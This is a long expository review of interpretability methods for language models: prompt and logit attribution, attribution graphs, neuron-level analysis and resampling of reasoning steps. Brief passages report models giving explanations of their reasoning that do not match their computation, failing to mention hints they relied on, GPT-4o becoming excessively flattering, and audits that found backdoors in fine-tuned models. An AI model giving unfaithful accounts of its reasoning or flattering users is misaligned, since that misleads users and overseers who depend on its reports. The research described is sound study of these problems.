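# Interpretability during training and the token-by-token attribution of a language model's reasoning

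## How a language model produces a token, and what it means to attribute one

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. A network computes with a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the network performs well. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out that developers need only design this procedure, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Most interpretability researchers therefore study a model after training to work out how it operates. Since 2025, several groups have done part of this work during training. Some build models whose predictions pass through named concepts, and others use interpretability tools to choose what a model learns. All of them need a way to identify where an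 output came from, and an attribution does this by assigning shares of the output to parts of the prompt, parts of the internal computation, or training examples.

### From a prompt to a token

Language models handle text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. The model continued with "Austin". This answer seems to require two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, but the prompt contains neither "Texas" nor "Austin".

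The model starts by looking up a list of numbers for each token in the prompt. The list that it holds at one token position is the hidden state at that position, and a stack of layers then revises it. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward step, which works on each position separately. Attention is how the position of the final "is" can come to hold something about Dallas. Neither step overwrites the hidden state. Each adds to it, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out:

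hidden state after a layer = hidden state before it + attention update + feed-forward update

The model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. In such models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt. The model predicts the next token from the hidden state at that position.

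It does so by scoring every token in its vocabulary. Each candidate token y has its own list of numbers, W(y), as long as the hidden state h. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the candidate's score, or logit:

logit(y) = h · W(y)

A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable. The system then picks the most probable token or draws one at random, weighted by the probabilities. It adds that token to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next one.

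Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so the final hidden state is the sum of the initial lookup and everything the layers wrote. The logit can be split into the same parts. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) uses this to divide a logit among the layers' contributions and, further, among the tokens of the prompt. Many models rescale the hidden state just before scoring, which makes the split slightly harder to calculate. The sum explains little by itself, however. If the feed-forward step of layer 20 contributed 1.3 to the logit of "Austin", we still wouldn't know whether that contribution depended on information about Texas.

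### How training sets the numbers

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. A language model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over all positions in a text. If the model gives "Austin" a probability of 0.5 and "Austin" comes next, the loss at that position is 0.69. If the probability was 0.01, the loss is 4.6. The gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter changes slightly. Training moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this on new text.

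Pretraining applies the procedure to a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning continues it on a smaller, chosen set, such as example conversations. Lindsey and colleagues show the difference with an invented-sounding name. Without chat formatting, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", which is a reasonable guess if the only aim is plausible text. In the chat format, where fine-tuning has discouraged such guesses, the model replies that it can find no record of him.

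In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the tokens of well-rewarded answers more probable. David Bau, who studies neural networks at Northeastern University, described this process to Yascha Mounk as strengthening a network's connections when it gets an answer right and weakening them when it gets one wrong, billions of times (*David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*).

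Neither the loss nor an ordinary reward includes a term for explainability. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) see this as the root problem, because researchers then look for meaningful parts in a system that nobody trained to have them. They are recommending their own model, but they are right about the objective. Whether meaningful parts form anyway is an empirical question.

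### Features, concepts and the tools for finding them

A single neuron, which is one number inside a feed-forward step, is a poor unit of analysis. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that individual neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis, superposition, is that a network represents more properties than it has dimensions, which it can do as long as few of those properties are active at a time. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are patterns across many numbers that a hidden state can contain more or less of.

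A feature is a direction or unit inside a model that responds to a recognisable property of the text. Claude 3.5 Haiku has one that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in a table of astronomical measurements and in an academic citation, where adding the volume number (36) to the year before the journal was founded (1959) gives the year of publication (1995). Nobody built this feature into the model, and a person labelled it afterwards by looking at texts that activate it. Sharkey and colleagues concede that the word "feature" still lacks a satisfying formal definition.

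One popular tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a few active entries from a large dictionary. Its first half turns the hidden state into a long list of activations, nearly all of them zero. Its second half rebuilds the hidden state by adding up the dictionary directions for the nonzero activations. On the Dallas prompt, it might use a few dozen entries, including one that is also active in passages about Texas. The entries don't capture everything in the hidden state, and the unexplained remainder can be large. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced GPT-4's hidden states with the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries. The loss rose to that of a model pretrained with a tenth of the computing power.

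In the definition that Madsen and colleagues use, a concept has two parts, something the model computes with, such as a direction, and a card for human readers. The card has a label, a one-sentence description and some characteristic words. One of their examples is "ranked-choice ballot counting". The card comes first, either before or during training, and training has to produce a direction that fits it.

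A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen property from a model's hidden states. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, to predict, while the model was still writing out its reasoning, which of four multiple-choice options it would choose.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it, and sometimes the information is not quite what the researcher had in mind. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) examined the point just before a model's written reasoning first names a wrong candidate, when the right one has not yet appeared. On a synthetic task, their probes on the model Qwen3.5-4B recovered the candidate about to be named 96.6% of the time and the eventual answer 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% by chance. So a probe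 that seems to have found a decision may have found the next word. The pattern is not general. With another model, another task and a different probe design, the final answer was easier to recover than the candidate about to be named, and Han and colleagues could not identify what had reversed the order.

### Three questions about one token

Bau reduces much of interpretability to two questions about a network: "what does it know, and what does it use?" Attribution is meant to identify what the network uses, and for a single token it can address three different questions.

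One can ask which prompt tokens mattered. The direct method removes a token, or puts a blank in its place, and measures the drop in the output's logit:

share of token i = logit with token i − logit without token i

Removing "Dallas" should lower the logit for "Austin" much more than removing "Fact". Another method takes less compute. It uses the gradient of the logit with respect to the input, which needs one or a few passes through the model instead of one for every token. However, the gradient measures sensitivity to a tiny change, and a person asking whether "Dallas" mattered usually has a larger change in mind. Replacing a word with a blank can also mislead if the model was not trained on inputs with blanks, because its response may reflect the unfamiliar blank more than the missing word.

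One can also ask which internal features or concepts produced the token. Here the attribution divides the logit into contributions:

logit(y) = sum of the contributions of all features + unexplained remainder

Lindsey and colleagues draw attribution graphs, which also trace how features influence one another on the way to the output. In their graph for the output "Austin", one route runs from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas and "capital" together to "Austin". Another runs directly from Dallas features to "Austin", skipping Texas. Both routes begin at the word "Dallas" in the prompt, so no score for that word could separate them.

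An output can also be attributed to training data, but people often confuse the examples it resembles with the examples it came from. Madsen and colleagues retrieve the examples whose internal representations are most similar to the output's, and they state that they claim similarity, not causation. Finding the examples an output came from requires knowing what the model would have produced if it had been trained without them. Leave-one-out attribution tests this directly by deleting an example and training again, which takes too much compute to do for each document in a pretraining corpus. Influence functions instead estimate the result from gradients and second derivatives, using mathematical assumptions that large networks do not meet. Even leave-one-out attribution can mislead when many documents contain the same fact. A page listing the American state capitals may closely resemble the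 output, but deleting it would probably change nothing because so many other pages contain the same information.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that attribution to inputs, to training data and to internal components is one problem, because each uses a function to assign scores and only the things scored differ. This is persuasive as an account of the techniques, since all three kinds of attribution use perturbation, gradients and linear approximation, but one kind of answer still can't substitute for another.

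### Two senses of reasoning

In this field, "reasoning" can mean either the computation inside the model that produces a single token, like the step through Texas, or the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes before its final answer. Bau calls the chain of thought "another output of the neural network" and says it gives a partial view and should be read with some skepticism.

Lindsey and colleagues found a case where a model's explanation of its reasoning didn't match its computation. Asked for 36+59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95. Inside the model, one group of features estimated the rough size of the result (somewhere near 92), another determined that it must end in 5, and the two combined to produce the answer. When asked how it got there, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The model gave this explanation after its answer, whereas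 a chain of thought comes before, but the cause that Lindsey and colleagues suggest applies to both. The model learned to write explanations by imitating those in its training text, but it learned to add through whatever parameter changes lowered the loss, and nothing in training required its explanations to match its computation.

Reinforcement learning does not obviously fix this. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues finding that reasoning models trained this way mention their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a probe on a model's hidden states to predict whether it would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Pushing the hidden states along the probe's direction reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the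 model and benchmark, and the written reasoning then often justified the reversed choice.

The chain of thought can still affect the answer. Every token the model writes becomes input for the next, so the text can carry intermediate results that the model could not have computed in one pass. Boppana and colleagues found that how much the written reasoning matters depends on the question. On MMLU-Redux, a test made up largely of recall questions, their probes could read DeepSeek-R1's final answer long before a second model could predict it from the written reasoning alone. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes and the second model improved at almost the same rate. For GPT-OSS, the difference between the two tests was smaller, and the probes were clearly ahead on GPQA-Diamond too. Han and colleagues' caution about probes applies here, but Boppana and colleagues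 also got much the same result when they cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately, which is harder to explain by an upcoming word.

### Faithfulness

The faithfulness of an explanation is the degree to which it predicts what happens when someone intervenes to change the thing it names. People often define a faithful explanation as one that reflects the model's actual reasoning. That is a fine aspiration, but the first definition is more useful because it specifies something to measure.

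Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Austin" has a logit of 10 and an attribution assigns 3 of it to a Texas feature. The attribution then predicts that silencing the feature will bring the logit down to 7. A researcher silences it and runs the model. If the logit falls to 6.8, the attribution was about right; if it stays at 9.5, the attribution greatly overstated what the feature did. Madsen and colleagues write the requirement as

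| observed change − predicted change | ≤ tolerance

and add a condition, that training must have prepared the model for the kind of change in question. Otherwise the test may measure how the model behaves in a state it would never normally enter.

For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than a fall in the probability of "Austin", which almost any damage to the model might cause. Similarly, replacing the addition feature "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with "ends in 9 plus ends in 9" changed the year in the citation from 1995 to 1998. These experiments succeeded, but Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and in some of their other experiments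 they had to push features well beyond their normal strength to see an effect.

Researchers disagree about when to do this work. Some would train the model for performance alone and compute attributions afterwards. Madsen and colleagues would build the explanation into the model, as they did with Steerling-8B, a language model whose predictions pass through named concepts. Others use interpretability to steer learning, using readings of a model's hidden states to alter its training data, gradients or reward. Still others would monitor training with the same tools but keep the readings out of the reward, because a probe may become unreliable once training optimises against it.

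## Explaining a finished model: tracing one token back through it

The case for explaining models after training is largely practical. Developers trained today's models for performance, and would have to train new ones to make them explainable by design. A post-hoc method needs only the model's parameters and a prompt. It puts no limits on the architecture, data or objective, so it cannot make the model worse, and researchers can try new methods on models that have already been released.

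Tracing a token can also be quick. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library with ten methods for scoring the parts of a prompt, tested on more than 15 model architectures. One explanation typically requires 10 to 100 runs of the model, or 5 to 20 gradient computations, which takes seconds.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues from principle that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up on those. "Designed" is accurate only for the training procedure. The comparison is stronger on access. A researcher who has a model's parameters can read every number in it, rerun it on the same prompt as often as necessary, and change a single number to see what happens, which no biologist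 can do with an animal.

### Scoring the tokens of the prompt

To compare the gradient and removal methods with a third, integrated gradients, it helps to write them as formulas. Let f be the output token's logit, x the actual input, and b a baseline input that stands for the absence of information, such as a row of blanks. The gradient and removal scores for input i are then

gradient score = ∂f/∂xᵢ, measured at x

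removal score = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by bᵢ)

Integrated gradients combine something of both. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the distance the input travelled:

integrated-gradients score = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In practice a program approximates the integral from a limited number of points on the line.

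These scores can disagree completely, even on a small function. An example is f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂), with both inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of (0, 0). The inputs are like two sentences in a prompt that give the same fact. Either is enough to produce the answer, and having both adds nothing. The output is 1 at the actual input and 0 at the baseline.

The gradient is 0 for both inputs. At (1, 1) their sum is 2, well past the cap, so a slight change to either one leaves the output at 1. The zeros are correct for slight changes, but they don't mean that the inputs didn't matter.

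Removal also gives both inputs a score of 0, but for a different reason. Setting x₁ to 0 leaves the output at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, and the same is true for x₂. Each zero means that the input was unnecessary as long as the other was present. Reading the scores as measures of importance would imply that neither input contributed to the output.

Integrated gradients give each input a score of 0.5. At a fraction α of the way from the baseline (0, 0) to the actual input (1, 1), both inputs equal α, so their sum is 2α. Until α reaches 0.5, the output rises with each input and both gradients are 1. After that, the output is capped and both gradients are 0. Each gradient therefore averages 0.5 along the path, and multiplying that by the input's total change of 1 gives its score. The scores add up to 1, which is the difference between the output at the actual input and at the baseline. This equality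 holds in general and is the method's main attraction.

The two scores of 0.5 don't show that either input alone would have been enough. Integrated gradients also give 0.5 and 0.5 for the function (x₁ + x₂)/2, where removing one input halves the output, so a user who sees only the scores cannot tell the two cases apart. Removing both inputs together would help, because this lowers the capped function's output by 1, while removing either one alone doesn't change it. But the number of possible combinations doubles with every token, and a prompt of 20 tokens has more than a million. KernelSHAP, another method in the library, therefore samples combinations to estimate each token's average effect over all the orders in which the tokens could be added. For the capped function this again gives 0.5 and 0.5, since whichever input is added first raises the output by 1 and the second adds nothing.

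Text adds complications that the small function lacks. A token enters the model as a list of numbers, so its gradient is a list too. By default, Poché and colleagues multiply each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the input, which gives something closer to a contribution than a sensitivity. Integrated gradients also need a baseline for text, and the points halfway between a blank and "Dallas" don't correspond to any word. For f, the library uses logits by default because softmax makes each candidate's probability depend on every candidate's logit, so the probability of "Austin" can drop merely because the logit of "Houston" went up.

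Each token in generated text is a separate prediction with its own set of scores. One of the library's examples uses the small model Qwen3-0.6B and a sentence about "HF language models". When the user selects "models", the highest-scoring earlier token is "language", which is plausible but not very informative. Critical tests of such scores are themselves disputed, but even perfect scores would trace a prediction back only as far as the prompt. Poché and colleagues sketch a case in which someone debugging an emotion classifier finds that the highlighted words look sensible, yet the predictions are still wrong. The user finds the cause only after examining internal concepts and seeing that "fear" and "sadness" are poorly separated, which leads back to inconsistent labels in the data.

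### Splitting the logit among layers and heads

Going inside the model, the easiest place to begin is the end of the computation. One can split the logit more finely than by layer, because an attention step consists of several heads working in parallel, each with its own pattern of which earlier positions it draws on, and the layer adds up what they produce. At the last position, then,

logit(y) = initial lookup · W(y) + sum over heads of (head's update · W(y)) + sum over layers of (feed-forward update · W(y))

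If the model rescales the hidden state before scoring, one holds the scale at its value for this prompt and multiplies every update by it. The split is then exact and takes one run of the model.

This method counts only what each part adds directly to the output. In an invented example, layer 5 adds information about Texas in a direction that has no effect on the logit of "Austin", and layer 20 responds to it with an update that raises the logit by 3. The direct contributions are 0 for layer 5 and 3 for layer 20. But deleting either layer lowers the logit by 3, because without layer 5, layer 20 has nothing to respond to. Direct contributions always add up to the logit, so they can't equal the effects of deleting parts, which overlap.

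The formula has a similar gap because it includes only updates at the last token of the prompt. Whatever the model computes at the position of "Dallas" reaches the output through an attention head that copies it forward, so the formula attributes the effect to that head.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example from a small 18-layer model. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which names an invented organisation, the model completed the acronym with "DAG". Features for the word "Analytics" contribute to that token mostly through later features, in layer 13 and beyond, that promote an A in the right place, then "DA", then "DAG". A split of the logit would credit those later features and give little credit to "Analytics". Recovering the chain requires knowing how the parts affect one another, which an attribution graph is meant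 to work out.

### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues begin by building a substitute for the model's feed-forward steps, which are hard to trace because they mix their inputs in nonlinear ways. The substitute is a cross-layer transcoder. Where a sparse autoencoder rebuilds a hidden state, a transcoder predicts what the feed-forward step will produce from it. "Cross-layer" means that a feature which takes its input at one layer can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one:

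feature activations at layer k = JumpReLU(encoder at k × hidden state at k)

predicted feed-forward output at layer m = sum over all layers k up to m of (decoder from k to m × activations at k)

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared error of the predictions plus a penalty on feature activity, so only around a hundred of the millions of features are active on a given token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers trained dictionaries of up to 30 million features.

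Replacing the feed-forward steps with the transcoder gives a replacement model that is not very accurate. For the 18-layer model, the largest version picked the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts where the original predicted the right token with less than 80% probability, so easy tokens did not inflate the figure. Even so, this much disagreement makes the replacement an unreliable basis for explaining the original on such prompts.

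They therefore correct the replacement for each prompt separately. They run the original model, measure the transcoder's error at every layer and position, and add it back as an error node. They also freeze each head's attention pattern and the rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The corrected version reproduces the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to approximating a curve by its tangent, which matches the curve at one point but may diverge from it on either side.

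With attention and rescaling frozen and the feed-forward steps replaced, the input to every feature is a plain sum of influences from earlier parts. Each influence becomes an edge in the graph:

edge from s to t = activation of s × connection weight from s to t

The connection weight adds up every route from the source's output to the target that doesn't pass through another feature. Some routes stay at one token position, and others go through attention heads to a later position. An attribution graph can therefore have a "direct" edge from a feature at "Dallas" to the output, although the same influence would appear under a head in the split of the logit.

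Suppose a Texas feature has an activation of 4 and a connection weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin". The edge between them is the product, 2. If the "Austin" feature also receives 1.5 from features for "capital", −0.3 from a football feature and 0.4 from an error node, its total input is 3.6. Without the Texas feature, the input would be 1.6, and if the threshold were 2, the "Austin" feature would switch off. The edges into a feature add up exactly to its input, but because of the threshold, they are not always enough to predict the feature's activity after a change.

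Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the support they give a token can't be traced further back. The share of a token's support that comes from error nodes is therefore a rough measure of how incomplete the graph is, which heatmaps over prompt words don't provide.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. An algorithm prunes the graph by keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, whether direct or through other nodes. At the default settings, it removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour that the graph explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain, so people sort the nodes into labelled groups. In the acronym example, three features respond to "Digital" in different spellings and contexts, and people group them into one box because only the initial D matters here. Ameisen and colleagues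 tried to automate the grouping but found no adequate method, so the diagrams in published work depend on a good deal of human judgement.

Finally, the researchers test the diagram on the original model. They suppress a group of features, usually by setting their activations to the negative of their normal values, and check whether downstream groups and the output change as predicted. On the addition problem 36+59, suppressing the features for "ends in 6" led Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer 98, as if it had added a 9 to a 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, rather than the 92 expected from adding a 6 to a 6, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits.

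Some of the agreement in these tests is automatic, because the procedure fixes the feed-forward outputs over a range of layers while it applies the change, which forces the effects within that range to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues, who used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, call this kind of validation trivial and give more weight to changes in the model's output.

### From "Austin" back to "Dallas"

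Suppressing features on the Dallas prompt adds to the evidence from the swap from Texas to California. In the graph, the "capital" features act through a further group that promotes naming a capital. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the ones for naming a capital barely changed. Suppressing "capital" weakened the features for naming a capital but barely changed the Texas features. The model named the capitals of other states when the Dallas features were suppressed, and gave completions that weren't capitals when the features for naming a capital were suppressed. The researchers had fixed their labels and groups before they ran these experiments, so they could not adjust their explanation to fit the results.

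This is good evidence for an intermediate step through Texas, but it does not show that the model needs the step, since the direct route from Dallas to "Austin" bypasses it. When the researchers substituted features for places that are not US states, they had to insert them more strongly to change the answer, which suggests that those features fit the mechanism less well.

Tracing a token back can also show that the model planned it in advance. Given a first line that ends in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Replacing them with a "green" feature changed the probabilities for the last word only when the researchers did this at the line break. They found such planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the other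 half, either the model did not plan or the transcoder had no feature for the word it had planned.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they call this share difficult to quantify precisely. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there, they believe their findings capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. These limits should temper any claim that the method explains a model, since it only partly explains some tokens, and the people who built it judged whether those explanations were satisfying.

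One of the gaps comes from freezing attention. The graph shows what information a head moved, but not why the head attended to that position. In the acronym example, the word "National" has almost no influence on the output, although the model must have taken account of the N already in the brackets. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where heads attend. Their suppression experiments also hold attention fixed, so they cannot settle this.

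Anyone can now look for further gaps. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library, *circuit-tracer*, that draws these graphs for several popular models with public parameters. According to its PyPI page, users can also set features to any value and observe the output. The library requires a transcoder trained for the model being studied. Training one takes considerable money and effort, and its features approximate the computation in the model's own neurons.

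### Reading the neurons directly

The transcoder would be unnecessary if the neurons themselves were understandable. The usual view has been that they are not, because many respond to unrelated things. But Ameisen and colleagues said that their procedure could use neurons instead of transcoder features and still yield useful insights. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders, and introduced a gradient-based method for tracing circuits through neurons.

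The gain for attribution is easy to see. A neuron adds its activation times one fixed list of numbers, v, to the hidden state. Its direct contribution to a logit is therefore

contribution of a neuron = activation × (v · W(y))

apart from the usual rescaling. If a graph includes all the neurons, the feed-forward steps need no error nodes. The difficulty moves from reconstructing the model to understanding what each neuron does, and sparsity alone doesn't solve that. A unit can be active rarely and still make no sense to anyone.

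In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons do make sense. He had earlier helped to establish the view that he now rejects, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis. He claims that researchers mistook the effects of poor tools and descriptions for a deep property of networks. In his view, the mixtures they saw were mostly "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron starts with one job and takes on related ones.

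Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years people cited it as proof that networks pack unrelated things together. He now describes it as a detector of V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while round shapes reduce its activation. These responses support his description because they show that it applies to more than the cats and cars it was meant to explain.

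For language models the evidence is thinner. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes the essay's preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B, a large model with public parameters. They concern neuron poles, a pole being one of the two directions, positive or negative, in which a neuron can be active:

| Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B | Share of neuron poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
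| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

The essay reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a direct comparison for the much older GPT-2 XL. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of its neurons, and he now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The change from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like measure of progress, as thezvi rightly objects. The models, the tools and the standard for calling a neuron interpreted all differ.

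Most of the disagreement is about that standard. One neuron in the essay detects the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata counts this as one job with offshoots. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look to him like neurons with more than one meaning. In remarks reported by IBTimes UK, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Cammarata answers that the network treats the grouped meanings as similar, so the grouping may not be a problem for the network. That may be true, but someone using a neuron to explain an output has to know from its description when it will be active, and a chain of associations that makes sense in hindsight may be hard to predict.

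Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that researchers can understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they have missed nothing, and that a harmless-looking neuron could combine with others to contribute to something harmful. Cammarata expects each explained neuron to narrow the possibilities for its neighbours, as in a crossword. He also hopes that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls that highly speculative. Dean Ball of OpenAI greeted the essay as possibly a historic event, but wrote in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* that Cammarata "may well not be right", or may be right about the finding and wrong about its meaning.

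One result in the essay complicates the case for leaving training alone. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. Cammarata reports that 99–100% of them are interpretable after ordinary improvements to the architecture, which nobody made for the sake of explanation, with the same model size and training data. If the finding holds, how well post-hoc methods work depends partly on choices developers make before training begins.

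### Tests of the neuron claim

The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. It concludes that feed-forward neurons are sparse, can be described concisely and behave predictably. The researchers trace the small circuits around a neuron to work out what it does, and they test descriptions in several ways, including whether a description helps to detect when the neuron is active, to simulate its activity and to write new inputs for it. These tests address the complaint about hindsight, since a vague description should do badly at prediction. The researchers also rightly use random directions for comparison, because a flexible enough describer might find a theme in anything. However, Cammarata is one of the paper's authors, and all of them are at Goodfire.

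Another group's test appeared on 23 November in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Shone and Dunlap (2026), who did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined what a neuron adds to the output rather than what makes it active. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, is active on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it promotes the token "John". An automatic description of the texts that activate this neuron did not mention John.

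In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is encouraging for token attribution, because a neuron's output is what enters the logit. It does not confirm Cammarata's 90%, which measures something else, and a neuron could still respond to quite unrelated inputs. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so someone reading a neuron graph would not have to reinterpret the outputs at each layer. Facts are still spread across many neurons. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them, although the neurons involved were generally related to that fact. An attribution that names the top three neurons for "Austin" could therefore be correct about each of them and still miss most of the neurons that support the answer.

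In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons beat both keyword search and similarity search at picking out harmful text, but classifiers that had learned from labelled examples usually did better still. Steering behaviour with neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, including backdoors (behaviours set off by a particular trigger).

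Post-hoc work has had few such uses. In August 2025 Potts, who is a supporter, wrote that he still had no success story in safety. His example was OpenAI's GPT-4o becoming excessively flattering. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, traced it by informal analysis and fixed it with further training and a new system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody analysed circuits or activations to do this. The audits by Shone and Dunlap come closer to what he wanted, but they used models that researchers had trained to have something to find.

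## Explaining a finished model: which steps of written reasoning mattered

An attribution graph traces one token, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. People who ask why the model gave an answer usually want to know which parts of the written reasoning led to it. Drawing a graph for every token would be slow and still wouldn't show which parts those were.

It is hard to tell which steps mattered, mainly because the text a model writes becomes part of its input, so a sentence can affect the answer in two ways. The model can attend to the sentence while writing the answer, or the sentence can change the later reasoning, which then affects the answer. Suppose a model writes "let me check this another way", does the check and finds a mistake. The sentence about checking may have no direct effect on the answer, but without it the model might never have corrected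 the mistake.

Sampling adds another complication. The same prompt can lead to different reasoning and different answers, so a researcher has to explain a probability:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over all possible chains of thought of P(chain | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, chain)

There are too many possible chains to add up, so researchers run the model repeatedly and count the answers. An ordinary gradient can't replace these runs, because picking a token is a discrete choice that gradients don't pass through.

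A sentence can also influence one that comes dozens of sentences later, and the chain often repeats information. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that after an intervention on an important step, the model can still recover the correct answer from other steps. Scores based on removal then fail to show that the step mattered, as happened with the capped function.

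### Resampling a sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of measuring the importance of each sentence in a model's reasoning. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten competition mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and generated one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

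An older approach is to interrupt the model after each sentence and force it to answer. If adding a sentence changes the answers, the change is attributed to that sentence. By this measure, sentences that carry out calculations matter most. But a plan may have no effect on a forced answer, because the model has not yet had a chance to follow it.

Bogdan and colleagues instead removed a sentence and let the model continue freely from that point 100 times. They compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the sentence. Many of the replacement sentences mean the same as the original, which makes them useless for the comparison, so the researchers kept only the ones that a separate language model rated as different in meaning:

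importance of sentence S = KL(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after S)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

In one of the problems, the model has to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first settled on 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13 the model proposed converting the number to decimal instead, and its chance of reaching 19 then rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer at that point did not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

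Across the 20 chains, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt had more influence than those that recalled facts or calculated. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller model from another family, showed the same pattern. The ranking by forced answers is therefore misleading about which sentences set the direction of the reasoning, although it may correctly identify where the result appeared.

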